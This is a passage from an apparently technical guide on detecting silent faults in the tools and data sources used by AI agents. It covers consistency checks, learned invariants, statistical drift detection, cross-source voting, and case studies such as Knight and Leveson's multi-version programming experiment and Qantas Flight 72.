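For one search, YouTube reported 3,899 results but returned only 16 videos. Its English documentation described the total as approximate, but the Spanish version did not. Segura and colleagues therefore counted the returned videos instead of relying on the reported total.

Both main checks can give the wrong result if the data change between calls. An added record can break the count identity and cause a false alarm. It can also make an ignored filter appear to work in a value-swap check, because the two counts differ. In a test with invalid dates at iNaturalist, four wrong answers passed the value-swap check for this reason. An operator can guard against this by requiring the counts to differ by more than they normally vary between identical calls.

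To rule out such effects, Segura and colleagues repeated every failed test and counted only failures that recurred. They also excluded searches that returned no results and, with a few exceptions, searches that returned more than 50. This meant discarding 464,309 of the 469,029 tests they generated. The whole run took 286 hours.

The count identity held on all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the identity failed on 11% of queries to working services, it would still hold on all 25 about one time in twenty.

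Even an exact check tests only whether the tool answered the query it received. Dip and colleagues replayed 60 queries that had led agents to wrong counts on live services, and the identity would have flagged only eight. In another 14, the agent had left out one of the two conditions. In the other 38, it had written a different query, for example by using plain words where the service expected a field name. The service's counts for those 38 queries were consistent.

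### The price in extra calls

The full count identity takes two extra queries for each condition, so a search with three conditions needs six extra. At two cents a query, that adds 12 cents to the search. A value swap takes one extra query per filter, so three filters add six cents.

Dip and colleagues used their own test service and six kinds of fault to measure versions of the count identity that need fewer queries. Checking only the last condition caught 88% of faulty results, compared with 97% for checking every condition. Stopping at the first failure caught as many as the full check and reduced the average number of extra queries on faulty results from 5.2 to 2.3. It didn't reduce the queries on correct results, because the harness must test every condition before accepting them.

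An operator who mainly wants to detect lasting changes can check one in ten searches, chosen at random. If a change breaks the relation every time, the check will catch it after ten searches on average. The agent will have received about nine unchecked results from the changed tool by then.

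## Monitoring outputs over time

A consistency check works only if somebody knows in advance which relation should hold. An operator who has kept a tool's past results can instead have a program learn from them what normal output looks like and flag new results that differ. Because this check is learned, a correct tool will sometimes fail it.

### Rules inferred from past results

Daikon is the best-known program for inferring such rules. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes how it records the values of another program's variables during runs and reports properties that held every time, such as x never being zero, or y = ax + b for some fixed a and b. These are called likely invariants because a later run may break them. Daikon checks for 75 kinds of property and reports one only if it would be unlikely to appear by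 chance in random data.

Some coincidences still look like real properties. In the paper's example, Daikon reported that a list never contained an empty item because the test run had never stored one, although the program allowed them. Similarly, a monitor that has checked a weather tool only in June may learn that temperatures are above zero and raise a false alarm at the first frost. A property that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of holding in 20 independent results, but only a 0.6% chance of holding in 100.

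Raz, Koopman and Shaw (2002), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection in Online Data Sources*, applied the idea to data from outside providers, looking for unreasonable values that arrived on time and in a readable format. In *Helping Everyday Users Find Anomalies in Data Feeds* (Raz, 2004), a program proposes rules and a person accepts them, rejects them or marks their numbers as likely to change. A traffic expert who tried this on data from a truck scale in a Minnesota road found problems in hours that had taken the scale's operators months to find. One rule flagged many single-axle vehicles, which the operators' own limits had missed because they covered only values that were too high.

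Alonso, Segura and Ruiz-Cortés extended Daikon to web APIs in *AGORA* (2023). About 81% of the rules it inferred for seven commercial APIs were valid, and the rules caught about 60% of planted errors. According to Ecosyste.ms, a later version tested on 20 APIs inferred valid rules 80% of the time but caught only 48% of planted errors. Since about one rule in five was wrong, somebody should review the rules before relying on them. According to *SATORI* (2025), the method's main limitation is that it needs varied calls, so *SATORI* derives rules from an API's documentation instead. These rules can also expose an existing fault that rules learned from faulty results would miss.

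### Outcome Monitors

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) used a program to learn rules for agents' tools, mainly with the ToolMaze benchmark. The program read 400 normal runs and accepted a rule only if it held in every result used for learning. The table shows the other conditions.

| Rule | Minimum evidence | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fields and types | The usual fields and types in past results | A temperature arrives as text |
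| Echoed argument | 2 calls whose results repeat the argument | The flight number is not the one requested |
| Positive value | 3 results | A negative price |
| Category | 4 results with at most 8 different values | An unknown currency code |
| Linear relation | 4 results, with at least 3 different values, that fit one line | A subtotal no longer matches the number of items |
| Date order | 2 results | An end date before the start date |

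Learning the rules took less than two seconds and required no calls to a language model. The researchers divided the tasks into five groups so that they never tested rules on a task used to learn them.

A linear relation between two outputs can reveal a change of unit. Suppose a taxi tool returns a distance and a fare, and the fare is always 3 + 2 × kilometres. If the distance switches to miles, the two numbers no longer fit the formula, although each still looks reasonable on its own.

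The minimum evidence required is low. If a field is zero or negative in 10% of results, there is a 73% chance that three randomly chosen results will all show it as positive. The subtotal rule in the table comes from the experiment, but in a real shop it would hold only if every item cost the same.

The rules flagged 79.6% of the wrong but well-formed results and 1.39% of the correct ones. These rates are for single results. An agent usually makes several calls per task, so false alarms affect a larger share of tasks, and 14 of the 114 fault-free tasks had at least one. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common faults are. It is about 37% if one result in 100 is wrong, but only about 5% if one in 1,000 is.

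Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the monitor on errors it was not designed for, using eight kinds of fault based on Wu's record of a live assistant. The person who designed these faults had not seen the kinds of rule the monitor used. Detection fell to about 46%. With one of the two models, the monitor caught 25 of 30 faults in separate values, but only 6 of 27 inside longer text. It caught none of the shortened results, which are among the most common silent faults in real services.

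The researchers also ran the detector on an existing collection of real responses from 427 public tools. It flagged 0.80% of the responses it had not learned from. Some of the flagged responses were marked as successful but contained an error message. The researchers did not check every flag, so the share of false alarms is unknown.

### The list of alternative tools

When a result broke a rule, the monitor passed it to the agent with a notice that named the rule and listed tools the agent could use to recover. The agent could ignore the notice. On 80 tasks in which a tool returned wrong content, four models completed 10.9% without the monitor and 28.1% with it. A fifth model went from 5 to 20 completed tasks out of 80.

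Further tests suggest that the list of tools produced most of this gain. Two models repeated 57 tasks with a general warning on every result, whether it was right or wrong:

| Addition to each result | Tasks completed, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 29 |
| Warning without a list of tools | 30 |
| Warning with a list of tools | 43 |

Most of the improvement came from one model, which went from 12 completed tasks to 24. In another test, Panthi and Abdelfattah attached a warning and the list either to the suspect result or to a later one that had passed the checks. The models completed 33 tasks in the first case and 32 in the second. These tests could easily have missed a difference of less than about 18 percentage points, so precise warnings may still help somewhat. But the rise to 28.1% better supports telling agents about alternatives than telling them exactly what is wrong.

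This study used injected faults, and the agents had never used the tools before, so their completion rates don't measure how well they notice a change. The monitor had learned from normal runs, so its detection rate is some evidence of how well it detects one.

### Comparing distributions

If a route tool switches from kilometres to miles, it returns 37 instead of 60 for the same trip, and checks on individual results miss the change because both distances are plausible. A monitor can detect the switch only by comparing many results with earlier ones.

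Suppose the natural logarithms of the tool's distances follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. About two thirds of the distances then lie between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median. Switching from kilometers to miles multiplies every distance by 0.621, which lowers every logarithm by 0.476. The table compares this change with a fault that makes every distance 2% too long.

| Measure | Definition | After switch to miles | After 2% increase |
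|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-value rate | Results without a value ÷ all results | No change | No change |
| Quantile | Share of new results below the old median, normally 50% | 68% | 49% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | Largest value of \|F(x) − G(x)\|, where F(x) and G(x) are the shares of old and new results up to x | 0.19 | 0.008 |
| Population stability index (PSI) | Sum over all bins of (b − a) × ln(b ÷ a), where a and b are the old and new shares of results in a bin | 0.22 | 0.0004 |

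The same formula tests both a missing-value rate and a quantile. If a share p of results normally has some property and a share q of n new results has it, then:

z = (q − p) ÷ √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

A z above 3 or below −3 is rarely due to chance if n is large. For example, if 2% of results normally have missing values and now 12 of 200 do, z is about 4.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares old and new results without assuming a particular shape for their distribution. At the 5% level, and with many more old results than new ones, it raises an alarm if the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds about 1.36 ÷ √n, where n is the number of new results. For 50 new results the threshold is 0.19, the same as the gap caused by the switch to miles, so detecting that switch reliably takes more than 50 results.

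For the population stability index (PSI), operators often divide the old results into ten bins of equal size and raise an alarm above 0.2. With few results, chance alone produces a high index. The average PSI for an unchanged tool is roughly 9 ÷ n, or 0.18 for 50 results. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Raj Shekhar Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with no change in the data. The PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 results a day, on an average of 1.6 days with 200, and on none with 300. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on an average of fewer than one day at each of these daily volumes.

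### Adding up small deviations

A test that looks at each day separately discards what it learned the day before. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total, which suits small lasting shifts and gradual ones. To look for a fall in a tool's values, the monitor calculates after each result:

z = (result − normal average) ÷ normal standard deviation

S = max(0, previous S − z − k)

It starts with S = 0 and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. To detect a rise, the formula uses + z instead of − z. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from adding up. By default, the statistics program JMP sets k to half the shift the user wants to detect.

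The switch to miles shifts the logarithms by 0.476 standard deviations, so k is 0.238. With h = 5, each result after the switch adds 0.476 − 0.238 = 0.238 to S on average. Dividing 5 by 0.238 gives a rough delay of 21 calls. A closer approximation gives about 18, because S can't fall below zero and random variation makes it rise slightly faster as a result.

The rate of false alarms matters as well as the delay. The software company SAS defines the average run length as the expected number of samples before an alarm, which should be long if nothing has changed and short after a shift. At the settings above, an unchanged tool sets off an alarm about every 131 calls. Raising h to 8 extends this to about 650 calls, but detecting a switch to miles then takes longer, about 30 calls.

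If a tool's distances became 2% too short, their logarithms would shift by only 0.02. With k = 0.238 and h = 5, the alarm would come after about 116 calls, hardly sooner than a false alarm. Better values of k and h would help little. A single comparison of averages with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 48 results for a 95% chance of detecting the switch to miles, and about 27,600 for the same chance of detecting the 2% error.

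CUSUM is better at detecting a gradual drift, such as the one in NSIDC's satellite sensor, than a rule that checks each reading separately. Suppose a daily reading drifts by 0.05 standard deviations a day. Without random variation, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would raise an alarm on day 24. A rule that raises an alarm when a single reading is 3 standard deviations from normal would do so on day 60.

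### Five false alarms a day

An operator with 50 tools, each returning 10 fields, has 500 fields to watch. If a program tests each field once a day at the 1% significance level, it will raise an average of 500 × 0.01 = 5 false alarms a day even when no tool has changed. If there is one real change a month, staff will see about 150 false alarms for every true one and may soon ignore them all, as happened at Knight Capital.

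The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm on a given day at or below 5%, each test must use a level of 0.05 ÷ 500 = 0.0001. The 5% limit holds even if the fields are related. The correction makes each test less sensitive, so the comparison of averages needs about 127 results to detect the switch to miles with 95% probability, instead of 70 at the 1% level.

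Another correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The program sorts the 500 fields from smallest to largest p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. It finds the last field whose p-value is no greater than 0.05 × i ÷ 500, where i is the field's position in the list, and raises alarms for that field and all those before it. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5% of the alarms are false. This procedure is useful on days when many fields change at once, for example because several tools share a supplier.

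The operator can also repeat a failed test the next day with new results and raise an alarm only if it fails again. If the two days are independent, this reduces false alarms from five a day to 500 × 0.01² = 0.05 a day, or one every 20 days, but delays each alarm by a day. A heatwave or holiday that lasts two days would still cause false alarms.

### Checking after every result

A 1% test has a 1% false-alarm rate only if the operator fixes the amount of data in advance. Testing again after each new result and stopping at the first alarm raises that rate. For example, repeating a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points in a growing set of results gives about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary confidence intervals.

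Tests based on e-values remain valid no matter how often someone checks the results. An e-value is a score that is never negative and, as long as nothing has changed, averages at most 1 whatever the earlier results were. The monitor multiplies these scores together and raises an alarm when the product reaches a threshold. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) sets the threshold at 1/α because, by Ville's inequality, the product for an unchanged tool has at most a probability α of ever reaching it. For α = 1%, the threshold is 100, and the risk of a false alarm is at most 1% even if monitoring never ends.

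Suppose a value is normally missing in 2% of results and the operator wants to catch a rise to 20%. A missing value scores 0.20 ÷ 0.02 = 10, and a value that is present scores 0.80 ÷ 0.98 = 0.816. While the rate stays at 2%, the average score is 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.816 = 1. If the rate is 20% from the start, the product of the scores typically reaches 100 after 15 to 20 results.

If 100 normal results come first, however, the product typically shrinks to about 0.0000002, and the alarm then takes roughly 70 results to go off. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) avoids this by starting a new product at every result and adding up all the products. This gives a weaker guarantee against false alarms. With an alarm at 1,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1,000 results, but a false alarm can still be certain eventually, as *Universality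 of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) explains. An operator with 500 fields needs the method in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025), which keeps one such sum for each stream of data and corrects for the number of streams.

The monitor should keep its set of normal results fixed. If it adds each new result to that set, results from a changed tool gradually make later results look normal, as *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) warns. The operator can replace the set after reviewing a legitimate change.

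### When the requests change

All these tests assume that the agent keeps asking similar questions. For example, if people start requesting more short trips, the average distance can fall almost exactly as it would after a switch from kilometres to miles.

| Situation | Short trips | Long trips | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 50% of requests, average 10 | 50% of requests, average 300 | 155 |
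| More short trips, same tool | 70%, average 10 | 30%, average 300 | 97 |
| Same trips, tool now uses miles | 50%, average 6.2 | 50%, average 186 | 96 |

The averages within each group distinguish an increase in short trips from a switch to miles. The monitor can also weight the new group averages by last month's shares. With more short trips, this gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 300 = 155, the same as before, while a switch to miles gives 96. Repeating recorded calls avoids the problem because the requests stay the same.

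Another way to make results comparable is to divide each one by a value predicted from the request, such as the straight-line distance between the two places. This also removes much of the ordinary variation. If the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1, the switch to miles is a shift of 2.4 standard deviations. In JMP's table of average run lengths, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 detects a shift of 2.5 standard deviations after about three results on average.

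*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) automates the check for whether anything besides the mix of inputs has changed. One classifier predicts whether a case is old or new from the inputs alone, and a second also uses the outputs. If only the mix of inputs has changed, the second classifier does no better than the first. For a tool, the input is the request and the output is the result. If old and new requests barely overlap, the monitor reports that it can't compare them, which is safer than reporting that the tool is unchanged.

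Agents can change the mix of requests a tool receives even when people ask for the same things. An agent may write different arguments after its model or prompt changes, or rephrase its searches when it starts to get empty results. Rephrased searches of this kind are a sign that the tool has changed, so a change in requests isn't enough reason to dismiss an alarm. Comparing only similar requests doesn't show whether the tool or the world has changed, since a real cold spell also lowers a city's readings.

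### Why a single agent gains little

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), an early comparison of detectors, shows how much data they need. The researchers altered sets of images, for example by adding noise or rotating them. The most successful method ran an existing classifier on the original and altered images, then compared its outputs using Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests with a Bonferroni correction. The table shows how often this method detected a change.

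| Size of change | 10 images | 50 images | 200 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 18% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 39% | 42% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 78% | 83% | 96% | 100% |

The percentages are for images and don't carry over to tool results, but smaller changes in tool results also take more data to find. A clear statistical difference can also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found one between the training and test sets of a standard collection of handwritten digits because the sixes slanted slightly differently, but it did not make the classifier less accurate.

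Newer detectors control false alarms better but still need many results. In Oda's tests, two older detectors, DDM and EDDM, had false-alarm rates of 65% and 100% at their default settings, and a third, ADWIN, missed 60% of one kind of change. Oda's own monitor made no mistakes in 40 runs, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%. It needed 500 to 1,650 results to report a change.

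An agent that calls a route tool five times during a task will finish long before any of these alarms would sound, and it has too few earlier results to establish a baseline. Even the average of 20 results has a standard error of 1 ÷ √20 = 0.22 standard deviations, nearly as large as the allowance of 0.238 in the CUSUM for kilometres and miles. A baseline that is wrong by this much can cause frequent false alarms or hide a real shift.

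An operator can detect a change much sooner by combining results from many agents. If 100 agents each call the route tool once an hour, together they make the 18 calls that the CUSUM needs in about 11 minutes. An agent working alone has to rely on checks that can flag a single result, such as a comparison with the straight-line distance or a rule learned from other agents' calls.

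## Comparing a tool with other sources

An agent with only one result from a tool can check it by asking another source the same question. Unlike a recording of the tool's past outputs, a second source can check answers to new questions and expose a fault that the tool has always had.

### The steps of a comparison

1. Choose a source with a different origin. For a weather tool, this could be a public weather station, but not a website that may buy its readings from the same supplier.
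2. Convert both values to the same definition, including the unit, place, time and period.
3. Collect a few hundred pairs of results while both sources seem to be working, and set a tolerance that only about 1% of the differences exceed.
4. Compare new pairs of results against this tolerance.
5. If a difference is too large, check the definitions and times again and repeat both calls. If it remains, ask a third source.

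Suppose a weather tool and a station in Oslo have nearly always agreed to within 3 °C. If the tool switches to Fahrenheit, its number will exceed the Celsius temperature by 32 plus 0.8 times that temperature. At −10 °C the tool will return 14, about 24 above the station's reading, so comparing the two reveals the switch even in winter, when a fixed upper limit of 60 would miss it.

A tolerance hides small errors in single results, but they show up in the average difference over many comparisons. If the ratio between two route tools' distances normally varies by about 5%, about 70 comparisons give a 95% chance of detecting that one tool's distances have become 2% too long. Detecting the same change from that tool's distances alone would take about 27,600 results, because trips vary in length far more than the two tools differ.

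A daily comparison between the old and new sensors would also have caught the drift in NSIDC's satellite sensor sooner. Their measurements usually differ by up to 100,000 km². With that gap as the tolerance, the comparison would have raised an alarm by about 5 February, 11 days before the error became obvious.

### What a third source adds

When two equally reliable sources disagree, nothing in the disagreement shows which is wrong. A third can suggest an answer. Suppose each of three sources is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority can be wrong only if at least two sources are:

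3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

The risk is therefore at most 0.725%. It may be lower, because two sources that are wrong in different ways don't form a majority.

If there is also a 2% chance that a common cause, such as a faulty feed from a shared supplier, makes all the sources wrong together, the risk for three sources becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725, or about 2.7%.

| Number of sources | Risk of a wrong majority, independent errors | Risk with a 2% common cause |
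|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.1% |

If errors are independent, a vote among three sources is wrong about seven times less often than a single source. With the common cause, it is wrong only about 2.5 times less often, and adding sources cannot bring the risk of error below 2%.

A common cause of errors can also lead you to blame the wrong source when the tool disagrees with two other sources that agree with each other. If each of the three is wrong 5% of the time and all errors are independent, the tool alone is wrong in 0.05 × 0.95² = 4.5% of comparisons, and only the other two are wrong in 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.24%. The tool is therefore at fault in at least 95% of these disagreements. If the other two also share a supplier that makes them both wrong 2% of the time, they are both wrong while the tool is right in 2.1% of comparisons, and the tool is at fault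 in only about 67% of the disagreements.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers have long used spare parts to make machines more reliable. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that this works because parts wear out independently, but that design faults in software aren't necessarily independent. In the 1980s, some researchers still hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the results.

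Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it. The program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of another program that they had tested heavily.

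The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If they had failed independently, these failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on fewer than 130 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

The shared faults involved students from both universities. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, some students checked for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' understanding of mathematics, since the specification was clear.

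Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students disputed the result. They blamed a "casual programming process" and too little testing. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that UCLA's experiments had never tested for independence, and that where UCLA reported failure rates, its programs had been less reliable than their own. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had also confirmed the result with 20 programs from four universities. Knight and Leveson had the better evidence on independence.

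Another objection matters more for agents. Mark Joseph, one of the critics, pointed out that when two programs fail in different ways, a vote produces no answer instead of a wrong one. Knight and Leveson counted this as a failure because voting was meant to keep a system running. A harness can withhold an answer when the programs disagree, so their figures may overstate its risk of accepting a wrong one.

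Voting did reduce failures. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the average group of three failed on 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the groups' rate would have been about 0.0001%.

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the method again because language models write programs cheaply. An operator could have a model write a second version of a small tool, such as a unit converter. But two versions from the same model may contain the same errors, as the students' programs did.

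### Three sensors on Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose down twice in less than three minutes. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. In its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that one of the three units supplying flight data had begun to send occasional wrong values marked as valid. The unit probably produced many of them by attaching the label of one quantity to the value of another.

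The wrong values included the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft stalls if this angle is too large. The other two units worked normally, so a simple vote among the three would have rejected the wrong angles.

For most measurements, the flight control computers used the middle of the three values, but they treated the angle of attack differently because sensors 2 and 3 sat close together on the right side of the aircraft. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, making the middle value wrong even if sensor 1, on the left, was right. To avoid this, the computers averaged sensors 1 and 2. If either strayed too far from the middle value, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next readings without comparing them. They rejected a unit altogether only if its reading stayed too far from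 the middle value for more than a second.

Airbus later reconstructed the first dive in a simulation:

| Moment | Angle from unit 1 | Angle from unit 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| First wrong value, lasting less than a second | Far too high | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 seconds after the first wrong value began | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |

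The computers reacted to 26° as they would to an approaching stall and pushed the nose down. For nearly two seconds, the captain's control stick had no effect. The rule was meant to protect against faults with a common cause, but it left a gap for a fault in a single unit. The ATSB knew of no other such dive in more than 28 million flight hours, so the gap was very narrow. Airbus redesigned the rule so that wrong data from any one unit could not affect it.

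Airbus's safety analysis had identified only one way for wrong angles to cause such a dive. If two units gave similar wrong values at the same time, the computers would reject the correct one. Airbus put the chance of this below one in a billion per flight hour.

Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, two angle-of-attack sensors did fail together on another Airbus model, an A320 on a check flight from Perpignan in France. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, from the French accident investigator BEA, records that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight. The crew later lost control while testing the stall protection, and all seven people on board died. According to Flight Safety Foundation, somebody had rinsed the aircraft without properly shielding the sensors, and water entered at least two of the three and froze. On a Lufthansa A321 in 2014, two sensors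 stuck within a minute of each other, at 4.2° and 4.6°, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*. These cases show that physically separate sensors can fail together and give nearly the same reading, though they don't disprove Airbus's estimate for the A330.

### Conflicting values on the web

An agent's sources are usually less alike than three sensors on one aircraft, so they disagree more often. For *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015), Li, Dong and colleagues collected data on 1,000 shares and 1,200 flights from websites in 2011. They ignored time differences of up to ten minutes, and differences in other numbers of up to about 1% of a typical value. They examined 25 items of each kind by hand to find out why the sites disagreed.

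| | Shares | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | 55 | 38 |
| Items with conflicting values | 83% | 39% |
| Conflicts due to different definitions or mistaken identity | 52% | 33% |
| Conflicts due to outdated data | 34% | 11% |
| Conflicts due to errors | 14% | 56% |
| Most common value correct | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| Most common value correct, one site per copying group | 92.3% | 92.7% |

Many conflicts between sources disappear once their definitions match. One site reported a quarterly dividend and another an annual one. Some flight sites listed take-off as the departure time, while most listed when the plane left the gate. Bloomberg's share data matched the researchers' reference on only 83% of items, possibly because it calculated some statistics differently. An operator who skipped the second step of the comparison could blame an accurate source. By contrast, one site gave a value of 76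 billion where most gave 76 million, an error that any sensible tolerance would catch.

The study also includes a silent change in StockSmart, a site that stopped updating its data after 1 June 2011 but was still answering queries in July. Excluding it raised the share of items on which all sites agreed from 17% to 37%. Most sites were fairly steady from day to day, but the accuracy of four stock sites varied widely within the month, so an operator can't assess a source once and rely on it indefinitely.

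The flight sites disagreed less than the share sites, yet their most common value was wrong more often. Copying explains most of this. Sixteen of the 38 flight sites belonged to five groups that shared data. The sites in one group of four were right on 53% of items, and those in a group of five on 71%. A typical flight detail appeared on only about 12 sites, so these nine sites could easily determine the most common value. Where 50–60% of sites gave the most common value, it was right only half the time.

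Counting each group as one vote cut the percentage of wrong results for flights from 13.6% to 7.3%. The values treated as correct came from the airlines' websites for flights and from a vote among five popular financial sites for stocks, so the stock figures may miss errors that those five sites had in common.

More elaborate methods give accurate sources more weight. They estimate each site's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others, recalculate the winning values, and repeat until the results stop changing. The best results were right on 96% of items on average, but no method was consistently best, and wrong information about copying between sites could make a method less accurate. With only three or four sources, an operator will usually get better results by finding out who supplies each one and allowing one vote per supplier.

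### Finding hidden dependence

The suppliers are sometimes easy to identify. Eleven of the share sites had the same page layout and took their data from one company, Financial Content. Some flight sites displayed a partner's logo, redirected queries or embedded another site's search form. For an agent's tools, the operator can read the terms of use and data credits and, if the code is public, check which service it calls. Two MCP servers by different authors may be wrappers around the same API.

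Identical errors are stronger evidence that two sources are not independent than identical correct answers are. Suppose two sources are each wrong 5% of the time and, when wrong, are equally likely to give any of 20 plausible wrong values. The table compares two independent sources with a source and its exact copy.

| Observation | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies the other | Effect on the odds of copying |
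|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the right value | 0.95² = 90.25% | 95% | × 1.05 |
| Both give the same wrong value | 0.05² ÷ 20 = 0.0125% | 5% | × 400 |

If the operator initially puts the chance of copying at 10%, one shared error raises it to about 98%. The error must be unusual, because separate sources may make an obvious mistake independently, as the students did with the straight line. Even if two sources made the same mistake independently, they should not count as two full votes on similar questions.

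Changes on the same day can also suggest that two sources share a supplier. If a source changes its format or values about twice a year, the chance that it changes on the same day as a given change in an unrelated source is about 0.5%. An operator who logs the dates of changes, outages and missing updates may therefore discover a shared supplier after only a few events. A holiday or a real event can also affect unrelated sources together, so the log should record what changed as well as when.

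The harness can also introduce an error shared by both sources. For example, if it uses the same faulty conversion for both, their results may agree and still be wrong.

### The model's own knowledge

A language model can also act as a source, and it is easy to query. Yang and colleagues tested 14 models without tools and found that they answered an average of 85% of arithmetic problems correctly, but only 55% of factual questions, many of them about facts that change. If a model and a tool disagree about today's share price or the current holder of an office, the model may be out of date.

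The model's knowledge is better used to estimate rough magnitudes. If the harness accepts any result between half and double the model's estimate, then with a good estimate it catches a timestamp that is 1,000 times too large and a force that is wrong by a factor of 4.45. It may or may not catch kilograms mistaken for pounds, a factor of 2.2, and it misses a switch from kilometres to miles, a factor of 1.6. A narrower range would catch that switch but would also reject more correct results.

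The harness should ask for the estimate before the model sees the tool's result, because agents often abandon correct knowledge for a tool's answer. It should also compare the two numbers in code, because models don't reliably apply even a rough check. When Yang and colleagues made calculator results between 2 and 101 times too large or too small, the models still reported 24.5% of the wrong results as answers.

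Asking the same model again does not add an independent source. A second model may not be much more independent, since both may have been trained on the same web pages, and a search tool may return those pages too.

### Comparing a sample of results

Comparing every result with two other sources triples the number of calls. When the tool and the second source agree, they already form a majority, so the harness needs to call the third source only when they disagree. If each is independently wrong 5% of the time, that happens in about one comparison in ten, so the harness can skip nearly half of the extra calls.

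For a tool that returns 1,000 results a day, with the other sources charging two cents a call, the costs are:

| Method | Extra calls per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Ask both other sources every time | 2,000 | $40 |
| Ask the third only after a disagreement | About 1,100 | $22 |
| Do the same for a random 5% of results | About 55 | $1.10 |

With the 5% sample, the first comparison after a lasting change comes after 20 calls on average, or about half an hour. If the change affects only 1% of results, the sample first includes an affected result after 1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = 2,000 calls on average, or two days. The operator can shorten this delay by sampling a larger share of rare requests, such as those involving distant places or unusual units.

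Comparing 5% of a tool's results with another source catches only one in 20 isolated errors, such as the brief wrong values on the Qantas flight. The harness should therefore always make this comparison before the agent uses a result for an irreversible action, such as a payment.

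## Deciding whether the tool or the world has changed

Suppose a tool that reports the average asking rent for flats in Oslo returns 17,700 kroner this week, after staying close to 15,000 for months. A monitor raises an alarm, which has four possible causes. Rents may have risen. The tool may have changed, for example by starting to include heating. People may be asking the agent about larger flats than before. Or this week's few listings may be expensive by chance.

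To rule out chance and a changed mix of requests, the operator can repeat last month's requests for a few days. If these give rents at last month's level while the average over all current requests stays high, the mix has changed. If both are back at last month's level, the rise was probably chance. If the repeated requests keep giving higher rents, either the tool or the market has changed.

### Five tests, roughly in order of cost

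| Test | Cost | If the tool changed | If the world changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again about a closed past period | One call | The old answer may have moved | The old answer stays the same |
| Look at unrelated items | A few calls | Many items shift at the same moment | Only related items shift |
| Look for a constant factor or formula | A few calls and some arithmetic | One formula often fits every item | Items move by different amounts |
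| Compare an independent source | Calls to the source, and work to match definitions | The source keeps the old level | The source moves too |
| Read the release notes | Somebody's time | An entry may describe the change | There is usually no matching entry |

The average rent for 2023 should not change unless the publisher announces a revision. If it has also risen by 18%, the tool has changed. If it has stayed the same, the tool may still have changed, because many changes affect only new data. This test would have missed the problems with both the drifting sea-ice sensor and Google Flu Trends.

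For the second test, the operator needs items that the same tool reports on but that the likely event would not affect. Rents in Oslo and Bergen may well rise together, but an equal jump in Lisbon on the same night suggests that the tool has changed.

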